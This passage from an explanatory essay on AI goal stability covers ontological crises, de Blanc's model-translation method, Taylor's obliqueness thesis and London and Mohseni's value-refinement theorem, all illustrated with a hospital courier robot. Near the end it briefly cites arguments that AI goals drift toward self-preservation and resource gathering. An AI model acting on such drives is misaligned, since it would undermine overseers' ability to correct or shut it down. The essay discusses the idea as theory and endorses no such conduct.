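| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method preserves the original goal. The second goal is harder to translate, because "third from the left" and "next to the right-hand end" were the same square in the old corridor but are different squares in the new one. The method gives the higher utility to the square next to the end. Someone who had meant the third from the left would disagree, and the agent's old utilities don't determine which interpretation is right.

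De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It handles only models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. The search got stuck at several different answers, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best.

A deeper problem is that the method matches states by what they predict, not by why anyone cares about them. Suppose the courier robot's old model has one state in which a sealed bag holds good blood and another in which the blood has spoiled. If the two are equally likely in every situation and the robot never finds out which it was, swapping them changes no prediction. The method could then attach the utility of good blood to the spoiled bag without increasing the mismatch.

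A more realistic crisis for the courier would involve the word "needs". In its old model, each patient either needs blood or doesn't. The hospital then installs a medical model that gives each patient's chance of survival with and without a transfusion. The robot has enough blood for one ward. The blood would raise one patient's chance of survival by 9 percentage points on ward 4, or three patients' chances by 4 points each on ward 6. If "needs blood" means gaining at least 5 points, only the patient on ward 4 needs it. If it means gaining at least 3, three patients on ward 6 need it and one on ward 4 does. Counting expected survivors also favours ward 6, by 0.12 to 0.09.

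When the surgeons cancelled the operation, the robot could still use its final desire to work out what to look for next. Here the robot has more information about every patient than before and still stores its final desire, but the desire has lost its content because nothing in the new model corresponds to "needs". An empty blood bank, by contrast, would frustrate the desire, but the robot could still identify exactly what would satisfy it. A robot that applied motivational consistency strictly would have to stop all its deliveries until someone translated the desire, because it couldn't tell whether any trip served that desire.

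### The obliqueness thesis

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor thinks crises like this are part of a general pattern. Her obliqueness thesis rejects both the strong orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that all final goals converge as agents become more intelligent. In her view, agents have parts that change with intelligence without fully converging across agents, so they don't divide neatly into a belief-like part that converges and a value-like part that stays fixed.

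One argument starts from the fact that real agents have too little computing power to maximise expected utility exactly, and simple agents often don't come close. Suppose the courier has a basic preference for ward 4 over ward 6, another for ward 6 over ward 9, and a third for ward 9 over ward 4. It would give up a little battery charge for each change of destination and end up with its original destination. A smarter version would notice the circle and reverse one of the three preferences, but the preferences don't determine which. So thinking more clearly changes what the courier wants, and two copies might change in different ways. A defender of orthogonality can answer that this only tidies up a badly made agent. That is fair for the courier, whose engineer could have given it a consistent table, but perhaps not for agents that nobody designed that way.

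Taylor's second argument uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method runs a market in which more and more programs bet on statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Their probabilities can settle at different values in different versions of the system, so they don't converge the way beliefs should. But they don't stay fixed like a utility function either, because the system keeps adjusting them to fit its other probabilities, and it is hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. If the system also uses symbols in the same theory to represent utilities, its judgements about what is valuable will shift as it thinks.

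This shows that one leading model of limited reasoning doesn't clearly separate the two parts, but an engineer may still be able to. If she defines the courier's utility as the number of patients alive at the end of the year, further thought will change the courier's estimate of that number but not the definition. The argument is stronger when nobody has supplied a definition that settles every case.

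The third argument is that smarter agents adopt more accurate models, so goals stated in those models tend to change too. Taylor finds de Blanc's kind of solution unsatisfying because a new theory of physics rarely just adds detail to the old one. Any translation distorts something. One could choose the translation with the least distortion, but someone has to decide how to measure distortion, and that looks more like a preference than a fact. (Taylor also appeals to the freedom to move a factor between an agent's probabilities and its utilities.)

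None of this establishes how much goals will change. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, where 90 would mean complete independence, but admits that it isn't clear what the number measures. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post, accepts Taylor's point and argues that goals also shift towards drives such as self-preservation. Bostrom agrees that most intelligent agents would try to survive and gather resources, but says this is because both are useful for almost any final goal. On his account, the desires to survive and gather resources are derived, and an agent can act on them without any change in what it wants for its own sake.

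Taylor has since offered a more concrete example in a comment on *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*. If developers reward an agent only for winning Minecraft, it fails to learn. If they also reward it for exploring and collecting resources, it is much more likely to win, although it then values things other than winning. This training method therefore produces competent agents more easily with some goals than with others. That counts against orthogonality for agents trained this way, but Arbital's thesis is about all possible designs.

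### Whether real values survive

Wei Dai, who has written about ontological crises in people, doubts that obliqueness makes much practical difference. As long as advanced AIs can end up with different values, and people hold or should hold only some of those values, which ones the AIs get matters as much as ever. Taylor replies that people would have less influence than they hope, since whatever survives will be a translation of the original values. Dai also thinks that the failure of de Blanc's method is very weak evidence that the problem has no solution, and that there may be a general procedure for carrying values from any model to any other.

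A more optimistic view is that real values always survive a better picture of the world. People still cared about each other after learning that humans are made of atoms, even though their description of people had changed. And if a believer stops valuing obedience to God after losing their faith, perhaps they had always valued something that still exists, such as a sense of purpose. On this view, we might even define an agent's values as whatever survives a better model.

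The example of people and atoms is a good one because the new model still contains everything that people cared about, under another description. But the definition would make the claim true whatever happened. If the courier's desire about "need" can't survive the new medical model, we would have to say that the robot never had that desire, even though it guided every delivery. Some believers can't imagine themselves without their faith, and might regard the person they would be after losing it as someone else. Before installing the new model, an engineer wants to know which desires will survive it, but she can only apply the definition afterwards.

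### Refining values

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe a change in values that an agent should welcome. They extend Jeffrey's decision theory so that an agent can split an option into more specific ones that it hadn't considered and decide how much it values each. Their main theorem is that the agent should expect to do better by splitting one of its best options before choosing. It has three main assumptions:

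- The agent's present value for the option equals the value it expects to give the option after refining it.
- The agent is genuinely uncertain about the result, so that the new options are certain not to be exactly equal in value.
- Refining costs nothing.

Suppose the courier values taking spare blood to ward 4 at 5, and its only alternative is worth 4. It then considers which of two patients there should get the blood. It thinks there is an even chance that it will come to value these options at 9 and 3, and an even chance of 5 and 3. If it is equally likely to pick either patient, the whole trip will be worth 6 or 4 to it, which averages to its present 5. But after reflecting, it can choose the better option, worth 9 or 5, for an average of 7. Refining has gained 2, because the best of several options is never worse than their average. If reflection costs more than 2, the robot should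 just go. (The theorem requires a continuous range of possible values, but the reasoning is the same.)

The gain depends on the robot being able to choose between the new options. If it learned only that the trip's value depends on something outside its control, such as who is on duty, it couldn't simply choose the better case.

It is also debatable whether the agent's final desires have changed. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. On reflection, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind, for pastries, so they can share it. But the arborist may have wanted more trees all along and only now worked out which part of the orange would help. In that case, reflection changed a derived desire. London and Mohseni reply, in effect, that refining values differs from learning facts, because extra information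 can hurt a player in a game, whereas they prove that refining an option raises both players' expected payoffs in the best equilibrium of certain zero-sum games. The mathematical difference is real, but it doesn't show that anyone's final desires changed.

The first assumption explains why the theorem doesn't conflict with Bostrom's argument for keeping one's goals. The courier treats its later values as a better estimate of what its present ones imply. Gandhi doesn't see the values he would have after taking the murder pill that way, so the theorem gives him no reason to take it.

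The theorem doesn't resolve an ontological crisis either. In London and Mohseni's model, the old option is always the sum of the new ones, so refining it only adds detail. "Needs blood" becomes a sum of survival chances only once someone chooses a cutoff. A courier that wants to do what the staff would want could ask them to choose it, but only if "what the staff would want" still means something in its new model.
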